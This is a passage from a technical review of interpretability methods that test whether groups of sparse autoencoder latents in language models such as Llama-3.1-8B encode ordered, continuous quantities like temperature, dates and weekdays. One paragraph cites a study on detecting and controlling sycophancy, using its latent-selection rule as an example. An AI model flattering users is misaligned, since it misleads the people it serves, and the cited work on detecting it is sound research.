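| Regime | Number of latents | Average sign of couplings |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About d | At least τ |
| Shattering | Much larger than d | At most −τ |
| Dilution | Much larger than d | Between −τ and τ |

Two latents that point in opposite directions fit none of these rows. Together they represent a line through the origin exactly, but they never fire at the same time, so the average sign is −1 in a group of only two.

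The team also proves that capture occurs if some d decoder directions span the manifold's subspace, the reconstruction error is small, and every pair of decoder directions in the SAE has an absolute cosine similarity below 1/(2d − 1). This limit is 1/3 for two dimensions and 1/5 for three. The opposed pairs that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma Scope SAEs exceed it.

The proof concerns an idealised encoder whose latent values can be negative. A circle centred on the decoder's offset spans two dimensions, but non-negative latents need at least three directions to reach every point on it. A standard SAE therefore can't capture such a circle in the strict sense.

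### A test with known shapes

The team tested the theory on their mixtures of 48 known shapes, where they could check the groups against the correct ones. The shapes came in eight types, from line segments to Möbius strips, and each data point was a sum of points from four randomly chosen shapes in 128 dimensions. The SAEs had 512 latents, and the team tried nine values of k from 3 to 25.

The team measured capture with a restricted R². For each shape, they greedily chose the n decoder directions that best explained the shape's contribution, set all other latents to zero, and computed the share of the shape's variance that the chosen latents reconstructed. The score peaked near k = 4, which matches the number of shapes in each point.

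The team fitted the Ising couplings without using information about which latent belonged to which shape. The couplings showed the clearest groups at a k of about 8 to 16, which is not the sparsity that gives the most compact code. Reconstructions from the groups reproduced the geometry of all eight types of shape.

The restricted R² is too low for opposed pairs. After choosing a direction, the greedy procedure removes everything along it before choosing the next, so the opposite direction adds nothing to the R². The team centred every shape, so an opposed pair could reconstruct a line segment perfectly, but the procedure would choose only one of the two latents and report an R² of 0.5.

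### Groups in Llama-3.1-8B

The team then studied layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote prompts that varied one quantity at a time, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with 150 different temperatures and "They are 40 years old" with 99 different ages. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt.

A steering experiment tested whether the model uses the resulting positions. The team fitted PCA to the activations for a quantity, kept enough components to explain 90% of the variance, and divided the quantity's range into 5 to 10 bins. They computed each bin's centroid and placed 5 to 10 evenly spaced points between consecutive centroids. They then added each point's offset from the overall mean to the activation of a prompt near the middle of the range. When the temperature prompt continued with "which is", the probabilities of words from "freezing" through "nice"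 to "burning" changed smoothly, so the model's output depends on position along the temperature path. The positions came from labelled inputs and PCA, so the result isn't evidence about the latents.

For the latents, the team trained 25 SAEs on 500 million tokens, each with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They used five types:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty
- JumpReLU
- TopK
- BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch
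- Matryoshka, which trains nested sets of latents so that the smaller sets also reconstruct the activation

They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, a standard that 16 of the 25 met.

The restricted R², averaged over quantities and SAEs, levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that these SAEs dilute manifolds. For straight quantities such as temperature and age, part of the excess in latents could arise because the procedure fails to choose both halves of an opposed pair.

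Tuning curves give separate evidence of tiling. When the team plotted the top ten latents in each SAE against 199 calendar years, the latents responded smoothly over restricted, overlapping parts of the range. Latents for a year's last digit are difficult to group. If such a latent also fires on other numbers ending in the same digit, its couplings could link years to ages and prices.

### Comparing the measures

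Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures: decoder cosine similarity, conditional co-activation, Pearson correlation, PMI and Ising couplings. They used labelled data to choose three latents for each of three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature), then checked whether each measure gave higher scores to pairs of latents from the same concept than to pairs from different concepts. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation separated the concepts most cleanly, while cosine similarity and Pearson correlation failed to recover them. The team drew no explicit conclusion about PMI.

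The test covers only nine latents, which give 9 pairs within concepts and 27 between them, and the team judged the results from plots, without a numerical score. A measure could separate these pairs perfectly and still produce millions of false matches among the 537 million pairs in a full SAE. Colours, days and temperature are unrelated subjects, so the test doesn't show whether any measure can separate temperature from beaches and sunscreen. The test also doesn't show that the Ising model is necessary, since conditional co-activation did about as well and requires only counting.

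### Searching without labels

The full search starts from a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 64, and reduces each latent's values to on or off. It then fits the couplings of an Ising model by predicting each latent's state from the states of the others, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary couplings. This avoids computing the Ising probabilities exactly, which would require summing over 2^32,768 patterns.

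Next, the Louvain algorithm divides the latents into densely linked communities. It uses the absolute values of the couplings, so strong exclusion links two latents as firmly as strong co-firing does, which allows the search to find tiles. The last step checks whether a few principal components explain most of the variation in a group's latent values, as they should if the group represents a low-dimensional manifold.

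The search recovered temperature, colours and political bias as separate groups. It also found a group the team had not looked for, which seems to represent the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues present it as an example of how the method can generate hypotheses. Unlike the temperature group, this group has no labelled inputs to check its order against.

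After finding the latents for days and colours, the team compared several ways to read a position from the top three. Projecting the original activations onto the space spanned by those latents' decoder directions reproduced the known geometry better than the other methods, including plotting the latent values.

Bhalla and colleagues call grouping after training "possible but unreliable". Many latents respond to parts of several concepts, which makes the pattern of co-firing less clear, and the groups can only be as good as the underlying tiling. They classify real SAEs as cases of dilution, which they say produces the least distinct communities.

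Goodfire also doubts that grouping an SAE's latents after training is the most efficient approach, and is developing architectures designed to find manifolds. Block-sparse featurizers, an existing alternative, learn groups of directions during training, but they don't fully solve the problem. According to *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), Jerpelea and Ananthram found that a single synthetic factor could still split across several groups.

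### Controls

The simplest way to control for shared topic is to use prompts that vary only the quantity. Latents for beaches and sunscreen are unlikely to fire on "Today it's 85 degrees Fahrenheit outside", but latents for temperature are likely to. Latents might still respond to the written number, as the last-digit latents do for years. Writing the same temperature in different units, such as 68 °F and 20 °C, can reveal this.

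Random groups show how often a method finds structure by chance. Levinson searched an SAE for Gemma-2-9B for groups that represent mixtures of three or more states, and selected 13 that passed a set of geometric checks. When Levinson divided the latents into random groups of the same sizes, only three passed. Levinson then tested whether a position computed from the whole group predicted the next token better than the group's best single latent. Five of the 13 real groups passed on at least one of two sets of inputs. None of the three random groups passed according to the results table, but one did according to its caption. Levinson intended this test to exclude tiling, but tiles could pass it because a weighted sum of tiles may predict a graded outcome better than any one tile.

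Latents that fire on most inputs need separate treatment. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the ten most frequently firing latents in an SAE accounted for a median of 7.8% of the total latent value on an input, and for more than 30% in some SAEs. The latents with the largest share were also harder to interpret and more redundant. Excluding frequent latents would stop them from linking unrelated groups, but it would also remove the opposed pairs that track a token's position in the text. Running the search with and without frequent latents shows which groups depend on them.

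A group should also reappear when someone retrains the SAE with a different random seed, though single latents often don't. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

Sparsity also has a large effect. Lim and colleagues called a latent stable if SAEs from two other seeds each had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They found that 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3% at k = 256, where only 21% fired often enough to analyse. At the two lower settings, the values of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, so matched latents usually had the same function.

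In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations. The latents that almost never reappeared individually still spanned similar subspaces in each run, which supports comparing groups of latents by the space they span. However, these subspaces had an effective dimension of about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, so they are far too broad to establish that a group of latents representing one quantity reappears.

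Changing the SAE's width also alters individual latents, as Leask and colleagues showed and Peng and colleagues' persistence counts confirm. A wider SAE might divide temperature into more tiles, which would change the group's members and their couplings. A fairer comparison would test whether the groups arrange the same inputs in the same way.

Bhalla and colleagues compared their SAEs in this way. Decoder directions matched only weakly, and latent values on random text matched slightly better. On inputs from a single manifold, such as the temperature prompts, latent values matched strongly, so the geometry was more stable than the latents. But they used labels to choose those inputs, so the result doesn't show that the unsupervised search would return the same groups from each SAE.

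## Does the group put inputs in the right order?

A search like the one Bhalla and colleagues ran returns a set of latents that seem to belong together. Showing that the set measures temperature takes inputs whose temperature is known and a group coordinate that rises with it. The test has four steps:

1. Collect inputs that cover the range of the quantity, and record the amount in each.
2. Fix the group, using other inputs or no labels at all.
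3. Combine the latent values into a group coordinate. If the formula has weights, fit them on one part of the inputs.
4. Compute the coordinate on the remaining inputs, and check whether it rises (or falls) with the amount over the whole range.

The held-out inputs in step 4 are essential. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, fitted a linear formula that reads a number's order of magnitude from activations in Gemma-2-9B. At one layer its R², the share of variance explained, was 0.99 on the training tokens and −2.92 on new ones, far worse than always guessing the mean. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, fitted 4,096 weights to just 26 numbers and got an R² of 1.0 at every layer. Random labels would probably have given the same result. Holding out whole amounts as well as sentences is safest, because a formula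 may do well on "70 degrees" only because that amount was in its training data.

### Why single latents mislead

Checking each latent alone can miss an order that the group coordinate shows. Suppose three latents tile five levels, and the latent for high levels is twice as strong as the others. In the last column, Spearman's ρ is 1 if the values rise at every step and −1 if they fall at every step.

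| Latent or coordinate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low latent | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.89 |
| Middle latent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High latent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Plain sum | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |
| Fitted linear readout | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Average of preferred levels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.33 | 5 | 1 |

Keeping only monotonic latents would discard the middle one, although the perfect order in the last two rows depends on it. Without it, a text at level 3 looks like one that doesn't mention the quantity.

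Bassi and Tomar ran a screen of this kind on Gemma Scope SAEs. For each of several quantities, they took the 20 latents whose mean values differed most between levels, and called a latent selective if its peak was more than three times its mean. For the depth of nested brackets in Gemma-2-2B, 15 of the 20 latents were selective and 4 were monotonic. For the order of magnitude of numbers, 12 were selective and none were monotonic, and Bassi and Tomar conclude that the SAE can't decompose magnitude into an orderly family. The counts alone don't support this, since even a perfect tiling has monotonic latents only at its two ends. The erratic tuning curves they report are better evidence. A formula fitted to all 20 latents would have been a more direct test, especially as a linear formula on the full activations reached an R² of 0.54 on held-out tokens.

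*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) grades prompts from −3 to +3 and keeps a latent only if its mean value never decreases as the grade goes from 0 to +3, or from 0 to −3. This rule selects latents that grow or switch on at successive thresholds, but it excludes any that respond only to mild sycophancy. Many latents would also pass by chance. Four means in random order are ascending one time in 24, so about 1,400 of 32,768 unrelated latents would pass in each direction.

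### Three group coordinates

The plain sum z₁ + z₂ + … needs no labels, but it suits successive thresholds better than tilings. In the table, it can't separate levels 1 to 3. The sum also depends on how strong each latent is as well as on where it fires. If the middle latent were the strong one, the sum would be 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, and ρ would be 0.

A fitted linear readout gives each latent its own weight:

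w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Neuroscientists use the same method to decode a stimulus from many neurons. *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2014) gives the weights that minimise the squared error as Q_rr⁻¹Q_xr, where Q_rr holds the covariances among the responses and Q_xr holds their covariances with the stimulus. Multiplying by Q_rr⁻¹ corrects for overlap, so two nearly identical responses share a weight instead of counting twice. In the table, weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 1.25 recover the levels exactly.

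Weights can also be negative, which suits opposed pairs of latents. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained SAEs on networks that solve physics equations. For each physical quantity, they compared a readout from the best positively correlated latent with one that also used the best negatively correlated latent. Adding the second latent raised the mean R² from 0.42 to 0.51. But a linear readout needs labels, can overfit, and pulls the coordinate towards even spacing on the labels' scale.

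The third option is an average of the latents' preferred positions, weighted by their values:

(c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …)/(z₁ + z₂ + …)

Here cᵢ is the level at which latent i is most active. *Computational Approaches to Access Probabilistic Population Codes for Higher Cognition an Decision-Making* (2019) describes this decoder for neurons. Labels determine only one number per latent, which makes overfitting less likely. Doubling every latent value doesn't change the average, so the overall strength of the response has no effect. This is a weakness if that strength encodes the amount. For example, a single latent whose value grows with temperature gives the same average at every temperature.

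The average can also distort the spacing between inputs. At level 4 in the table, the strong latent pulls the average to 4.33. *Approximate Methods for State-Space Models* (2010) describes a similar bias in the population vector, which estimates a movement by adding up neurons' preferred directions, each weighted by how much the neuron fires. The estimate is biased if the preferred directions are unevenly spread. Five redundant latents for heat and one for cold would bias the average in much the same way, though the inputs might still be in the right order.

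A linear readout is the best of the three for testing whether a group contains the order at all, because it works with every code. If the average gives the same order, overfitting is a less likely explanation.

### Rank correlation and isotonic regression

Spearman's ρ replaces the amounts and the coordinates with their ranks, then computes the Pearson correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties, this is

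ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's two ranks.

Kendall's τ compares every pair of inputs. It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. The plain sum in the table orders seven of the ten pairs correctly and ties the other three, so its τ is 0.7. (A common variant, τ-b, corrects for ties and gives 0.84.)

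Spearman's ρ squares the rank differences, so it is more sensitive than Kendall's τ to large displacements and less sensitive to many small ones. If ten inputs each swap places with a neighbour (2, 1, 4, 3 and so on), ρ is 0.94 and τ is 0.78. If only the lowest and highest of the ten swap places, ρ is 0.02 and τ is 0.24.

Both can hide a reversal in one part of the range. A coordinate that rises over the first 90 of 100 levels and then falls at the same rate still has a ρ of 0.99. Projecting a curved path onto a straight line could produce this pattern.

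Isotonic regression shows where the order breaks down. It finds the sequence closest to the data in squared distance that never decreases. Whenever a value is lower than the one before, it replaces both with their mean, and it keeps merging until no drops remain. For example, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 becomes 1, 2, 3.5, 3.5, 5, where the flat stretch marks the values that were out of order.

Comparing the isotonic fit with a straight-line fit helps show whether inputs that are in order are also evenly spaced. Suppose the numbers 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 have coordinates 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The isotonic fit explains all the variance in the coordinates, while a straight line explains only 58%. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the numbers also explains all of it, so whether the spacing is even depends on the scale used. The comparison also needs held-out inputs, because the isotonic fit is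 the best fit among all non-decreasing sequences, including rising straight lines, and so always does at least as well as a rising line on the training data.

Most latent values are exactly 0, so an order test needs to handle ties carefully. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) reports an analysis that ranked latents by how well they separated two kinds of image. The code broke ties by row position, so latents with no real activity scored as near-perfect detectors. In an order test with rows sorted by temperature, the same error would give a latent that is always 0 a ρ of 1. Giving tied inputs their average rank prevents this.

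### How language models space numbers

Studies of how models represent numbers show that order is hard to separate from spacing. They use activations directly, but the same problem affects a coordinate computed from latents.

In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models space numbers logarithmically, as people are thought to. They sampled numbers from clusters around powers of ten and put each into a prompt that repeats numbers, such as "5=5, 98=98, 12=12, 1003=". They recorded the activation at the final equals sign, keeping only numbers that the model repeated correctly. They then reduced each activation to one coordinate with PCA and, separately, with partial least squares (PLS), which finds the direction that covaries most with the numbers' values.

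To measure spacing, they fitted the gaps between successive cluster means to αβ^i, where i is the cluster's index. A β of 10 means even spacing, 1 means logarithmic spacing, and less than 1 means stronger compression than logarithmic. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random letter strings of the same token lengths as the numbers.

| Model | ρ, numbers (PCA) | ρ, letters (PCA) | ρ, numbers (PLS) | ρ, letters (PLS) | β, numbers (PCA) | β, numbers (PLS) |
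|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |

Five of the six PLS values are below 10, which indicates compression by AlQuabeh and colleagues' own index, β, although they conclude that only PCA reveals systematic compression. A β of 2 means that the coordinate grows roughly as the number to the power 0.3. The exception, Mistral-7B, has a standard deviation of 8.28. The two methods therefore disagree mainly about the amount of compression, as expected, since PLS uses the numbers themselves as its target. The PCA values don't consistently show logarithmic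 spacing. Mistral-7B is closest to it, and the value for Llama-3.1-8B means little because its ρ is only 0.41.

The letter strings are a bigger problem. In Pythia and Mistral, PCA orders them almost as well as the numbers. PLS orders them at least as well as the numbers in three of the six models, so much of the order could reflect text length. The clusters also inflate ρ. A coordinate that put five equal clusters in the right order but tied all the inputs within each cluster would have a ρ of 0.98.

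In a second experiment, the team asked models for the birth years of celebrities and recorded the activation at the question mark, before any digits appeared. With PLS, ρ was 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B but 0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B. The paper mentions no held-out inputs for these fits, so 0.84 may be too high.

Cacioli's evidence for compression is stronger. He placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five carrier sentences, averaged the activations for each number and measured the distances between all 325 pairs. In the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these distances had a Spearman correlation of 0.93–0.96 with the differences between the numbers' logarithms, and 0.51–0.69 with the differences between the numbers themselves. The logarithm alone accounted for 55–63% of the variance in the distances, and the number of digits for 8–15%. Nouns matched to the numbers by frequency showed no such pattern.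 Cacioli cautions that any smooth compression would give similar correlations. His distances also use every dimension of the activation, so they don't show that the numbers are in order along any single coordinate.

A linear readout can recover a number's logarithm, but it may not transfer to other notation. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), Yuchi, Du and Eisner trained readouts on Mistral-7B, chose the layer using validation data and tested on separate data. R² exceeded 0.998 on prompts that mixed ordinary and scientific notation. A readout trained only on ordinary notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary notation. For numbers in real scientific papers, R² was 0.51.

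Even for the near-perfect readouts, comparing predicted magnitudes identified the larger of two numbers no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%. A readout can therefore score highly across several orders of magnitude and still order close numbers randomly, so a test should also report accuracy on close pairs.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

A researcher who searches an SAE for latents that correlate with temperature will find some even if none represent it. If 32,768 unrelated latents had roughly normal values, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.3 on 150 inputs and 0.8 on 20. An ordinary p-value doesn't correct for this search, because it is calculated as if the winning latent had been the only one tested.

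A permutation test can account for the search, provided that it repeats it:

1. Shuffle the temperatures among the inputs. If several sentences share a temperature, move them together.
2. Redo every choice that used the temperatures, including the latents, the weights, the layer and the type of coordinate.
3. Record the score of the winner.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as well as the real labels.

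Groups formed from Ising couplings can stay fixed when the temperatures are shuffled, because the temperatures weren't used to form them. But if the researcher then picked the group that best matched temperature, they have to pick the best match again after each shuffle.

Patil and colleagues applied this method to single latents. They shuffled each physical quantity 500 times and each time recorded its highest correlation with any of the 512 latents. The real maxima were more than 10 standard deviations above the mean of the shuffled maxima. That figure is probably too high, because the quantities vary smoothly over space and time and shuffling destroys this smoothness. Two unrelated smooth patterns can correlate by chance much more strongly than a smooth pattern and a shuffled one. Consecutive tokens from one document raise the same problem, so it is better to shuffle labels between documents.

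Having few levels also limits how strong the evidence can be. Five levels have 120 possible orders, and two of them are perfectly monotonic, one rising and one falling. So even a perfect result has a p-value of at least 1/60, or about 0.017, before correcting for selection. Adding more sentences at the same five levels doesn't lower this minimum.

When a quantity has few levels, a latent that detects only one extreme can also appear to track the whole range. In Gemma-2-2B, Bassi and Tomar found four latents that ranked among the top 20 for several quantities but responded mainly to the value zero. If eleven bracket depths are equally common, a latent that only separates depth 0 from the rest has an absolute ρ of 0.5. Repeating the test without the lowest and highest levels shows whether a latent only detects an extreme.

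### Confounds and paired inputs

A permutation test rules out chance, but it doesn't show which property of the inputs produces the order. Besides a shared topic, the cause could be token count, because larger numbers often take more tokens, or the length of the activation vector. If that length grows with temperature, many latent values will grow too, and so will their plain sum. A simple check is to rank the inputs by token count alone and by vector length alone. If either ranking is as accurate as the group coordinate's, the group may have nothing to do with temperature.

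Pairs of inputs that differ in only one attribute give better control. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as its breast pattern from solid to spotted, while keeping the pose and background the same. They had already used ordinary photographs to match each attribute to a group of up to three latents, and a group counts as active if any of its latents fires. The score is the rate at which groups for added attributes switch on plus the rate at which groups for removed attributes switch off, with changes in the wrong direction counted as negative.

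The score on edited pairs was close to zero for an untrained SAE. It also revealed matches that held only on the photographs. As TopK SAEs grew to 2,048 latents, the match between latents and bird attributes improved, but the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. Larger SAEs have more latents to choose from, so they produce more accidental matches.

Klotz and colleagues treat each latent as either on or off, so they count a change from weak to strong activation as no change. For a graded quantity, the test can instead compare the group coordinate on pairs of prompts that differ only in a two-digit temperature. The coordinate should be higher for the hotter prompt. If there are no ties, Kendall's τ restricted to these pairs is twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus one.

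In some pairs, the larger amount should have the smaller number, as in "90 seconds" and "2 hours". A group that only orders written numbers will get these pairs wrong. Cacioli's results suggest that many groups would. In the models he tested, activations for the same duration or distance in two different units were less similar than activations for two different amounts in the same unit.

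## Are there real intermediate values or only a few distinct levels?

A group of latents can order inputs well even if its values cluster around only a few levels. Suppose a group coordinate is close to 0 for every cold temperature, 1 for every mild one and 2 for every hot one, and rises slightly with temperature within each category. Spearman's ρ between the coordinate and temperature is then 1, but the group represents three ordered categories with wide gaps between them. A continuous group would also give 60 °F its own position, partway between 50 °F and 70 °F.

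### Gaps, overlap and held-out levels

Gaps in the coordinate's distribution are the most direct sign of distinct levels, and Hartigan's dip test can detect them. The test takes the cumulative distribution (the share of inputs at or below each position) and measures its distance from the closest single-peaked distribution. Three equal, tight clusters have a dip of about 0.17. For 150 inputs drawn from a uniform distribution, the dip exceeds roughly 0.04 in 5% of samples.

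The inputs have to cover the range evenly, because ordinary text mentions 70 °F more often than 67 °F, which could give even a continuous coordinate several peaks. Using many sentences per temperature causes the opposite problem, because differences in wording can blur separate clusters together. Averaging the coordinate over all sentences at each temperature reduces this blurring. A gap may also come from the SAE, because latents that switch on at successive thresholds make the coordinate jump even when the underlying activation changes smoothly. The test is therefore worth repeating on the activations themselves.

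When latents tile a variable, intermediate values depend on overlap between neighbouring tuning curves. If the latents for cold and mild weather are both half active at 45 °F, a weighted sum can place that temperature between their peaks. If one latent switches off exactly where the next switches on, the sum jumps. The overlap has to occur on single inputs, because an average activation of 0.5 can also mean that a latent is fully active on half the sentences and silent on the rest.

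Another test leaves out one level, fits a readout on the other levels and predicts the missing one. Suppose three latents tile five levels, with values (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1). A linear readout fitted without level 3 still predicts 3 for it, because the middle latent is also active at levels 2 and 4. If every level had its own latent, the latent for level 3 would never fire in the training data, so the readout couldn't learn a weight for it. The omitted range must be narrower than a latent's tuning curve, or a continuous tiling will fail for the same reason.

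### Weekday and month circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made one of the earliest checks for intermediate values in a group of latents, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. To find features that need several dimensions, they grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For GPT-2 Small, they divided about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. For Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 latents to its two nearest neighbours and removed links with a similarity below 0.5, which left about 2,700 clusters. They then reconstructed activations from one cluster's latents at a time and plotted the results with PCA.

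Two indices test whether a cluster's points in a plane, f, could be two simpler features combined. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where a and b are the positions along two perpendicular axes, I is their mutual information (how much one reveals about the other), and the minimum is over all rotations of the axes. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so they would score near zero. The mixture index is

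M(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

where the maximum is over all vectors v and offsets c. It is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around some straight line. With ε = 0.1, the band extends on each side of the line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from it. A high value suggests features that never occur together, such as different dog breeds.

To estimate S, Engels and colleagues tried 1,000 rotations and sorted the points into a 40 × 40 grid. They found the best band for M by gradient descent, and averaged both indices over planes formed by successive principal components. A feature that can't be split should have a high S and a low M. They ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the product of S and 1 − M, and the clusters for weekdays, months and twentieth-century years came 9th, 28th and 15th. Another way of combining the indices moved months down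 to 105th. The points in all three clusters lay in order around a circle. Mistral had circles for weekdays and months, but the team found no other obvious cases among the roughly 2,000 Mistral clusters they inspected.

Neither index tests for continuity. For points spread evenly around a circle, M is about 0.22 at ε = 0.1. For seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon, it is about 0.29, because a line can pass through two corners. Neither shape is separable, since knowing one coordinate narrows down the other.

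The weekday plots resembled a heptagon, with no points between neighbouring days. The team therefore wrote phrases for intermediate times, such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected Mistral's layer-30 activations for them onto the plane of the unmodified weekdays. The "very early" phrases moved towards the previous day and the "very late" phrases towards the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

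Adding a fixed "late" vector to every day wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would move days forwards on one side of the circle and backwards on the other. The model therefore seems to combine the time with the day. But each pair of phrases adds only two points per day, and the team judged the shifts from a plot.

The new points could also be blends of two days. The midpoint between neighbouring corners of a heptagon is still 90% as far from the centre as the corners are, so a blend would be hard to distinguish from a point on the circle. Mistral's weekday cluster has a "weekend" point between Saturday and Sunday. The word covers both days, so a point between two days need not represent a time halfway between them.

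These were early results on models from 2019 and 2023. Later work has confirmed the circles, but finding them has proved more complicated. Bhalla and colleagues also found a weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B, but decoder similarity failed to recover their groups of latents. When they moved the model's activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, its output word probabilities changed smoothly. This shows that the model responds to positions between the days, but the change would also be smooth if the model were only shifting its preference from "Wednesday" to "Thursday".

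### Distances along the path

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats a feature as a set of values with a distance between every pair, such as the number of years between two dates. Its continuous correspondence hypothesis is that each value has its own direction in activation space, and that nearby values have nearby directions. Under this hypothesis, an interval of values becomes an unbroken curve, while a set of seven separate values becomes seven points.

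A second hypothesis links the spacing of the directions to the quantity. For two nearby values a distance d apart, it assumes that the cosine similarity of their directions is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that decreases at zero. For vectors u and v of length one,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

The cosine is 1 when d is 0, so for small d it is approximately 1 + g′(0)d². Substituting this gives

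‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) · d

Adding up many small steps shows that the length of any stretch of the path is proportional to the change in the quantity, however the path bends. The straight-line distance between two far-apart values may not be proportional to the difference between them, because the path can curve back.

The team tested this on the representations of twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. They scaled the activations to length one, linked each point to its 10 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between points along these links. Ordering the points by the length of this route from 1900 gave a Spearman correlation above 0.99 and a Kendall correlation of 0.97 with the true years.

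The years were unevenly spaced along the path, with recent years further apart. When Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year of GPT-2's release, distances along the path had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on the new scale. On that scale, the distance from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times the distance from 1900 to 1909. They adopted this scale after the ordinary one had failed, and other scales that stretch recent years might fit equally well. In an OpenAI text-embedding model, dates within a year formed a loop whose distances had a correlation of 0.97 with calendar distances, with no such adjustment needed.

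Order and distance can both look good even if the years form separate clusters, because the team chose the smallest number of neighbours that joined all points into one graph, and raising this number eventually links any clusters. Comparing the longest links with typical ones would reveal gaps between clusters. The team discusses a different problem, in which links cut across bends in the path and make distant points seem close. Year tokens also come only in whole years, so they can't show what lies between 1950 and 1951.

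A follow-up, Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, uses inputs that usually don't state the quantity at all. The data were the names of 29,503 songs, films and books with release dates from 1950 to 2020, such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". The method, called the Manifold Probe, finds functions of the date that a linear readout can predict from activations in Llama 2-7B. For each function f, it minimises

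Σ(f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂∫f″(z)² dz

where zᵢ is the release date, xᵢ is the activation, and w and b define the readout. The last two terms discourage large weights and sharp bends. Each f must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out a constant, and must be uncorrelated with the functions already found. A second regression finds the direction in activation space that goes with each function, and together these directions trace a curve.

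Modell rotated the first five functions to make each one close to zero over most of the range, and they then roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. That resembles a tiling, although the method uses no SAE and the rotation favours localised functions. The curve is smooth partly because the formula penalises sharp bends. Modell tested the readouts on works held out from training, but the split didn't hold out whole years. A stronger test of intermediate values would be to leave out a span such as 1980 to 1984 and then predict those dates.

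### From "some of" to "all of"

In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied latents that fire together in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b. They linked pairs of latents by Jaccard overlap, then removed the weaker links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. In GPT-2, they counted a latent as active only if its value exceeded 1.5, which reduces noise but hides weak overlap. They then applied PCA to the latent values within each group. In Gemma, they searched groups of five to seven latents for interpretable cases, so their examples aren't a random sample.

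Their best example of a graded quantity is a group of latents in layer 12 of Gemma that fires on the word "of". One latent is active throughout, and others respond to "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some" latent is more active than the "all" latent on "many of", but less active on "almost all of". The ratio of these two activations could therefore serve as a coordinate for the proportion a phrase expresses.

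The evidence consists of average latent values for groups of phrases. An average halfway between "some" and "all" could come from inputs with intermediate values or from a mixture of inputs near each end. The published grouping code also puts "many of", "most of", "almost all of" and "nearly all of" in one category, so averages over its categories can't show an order among these phrases. The main SAE had about 80 active latents per token. In a sparser SAE with about 22, Clarke and colleagues found a similar group whose categories were much more distinct, so the smooth transition may depend partly on how many latents the SAE can use at once.

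Other groups had a finer resolution or an incomplete range:

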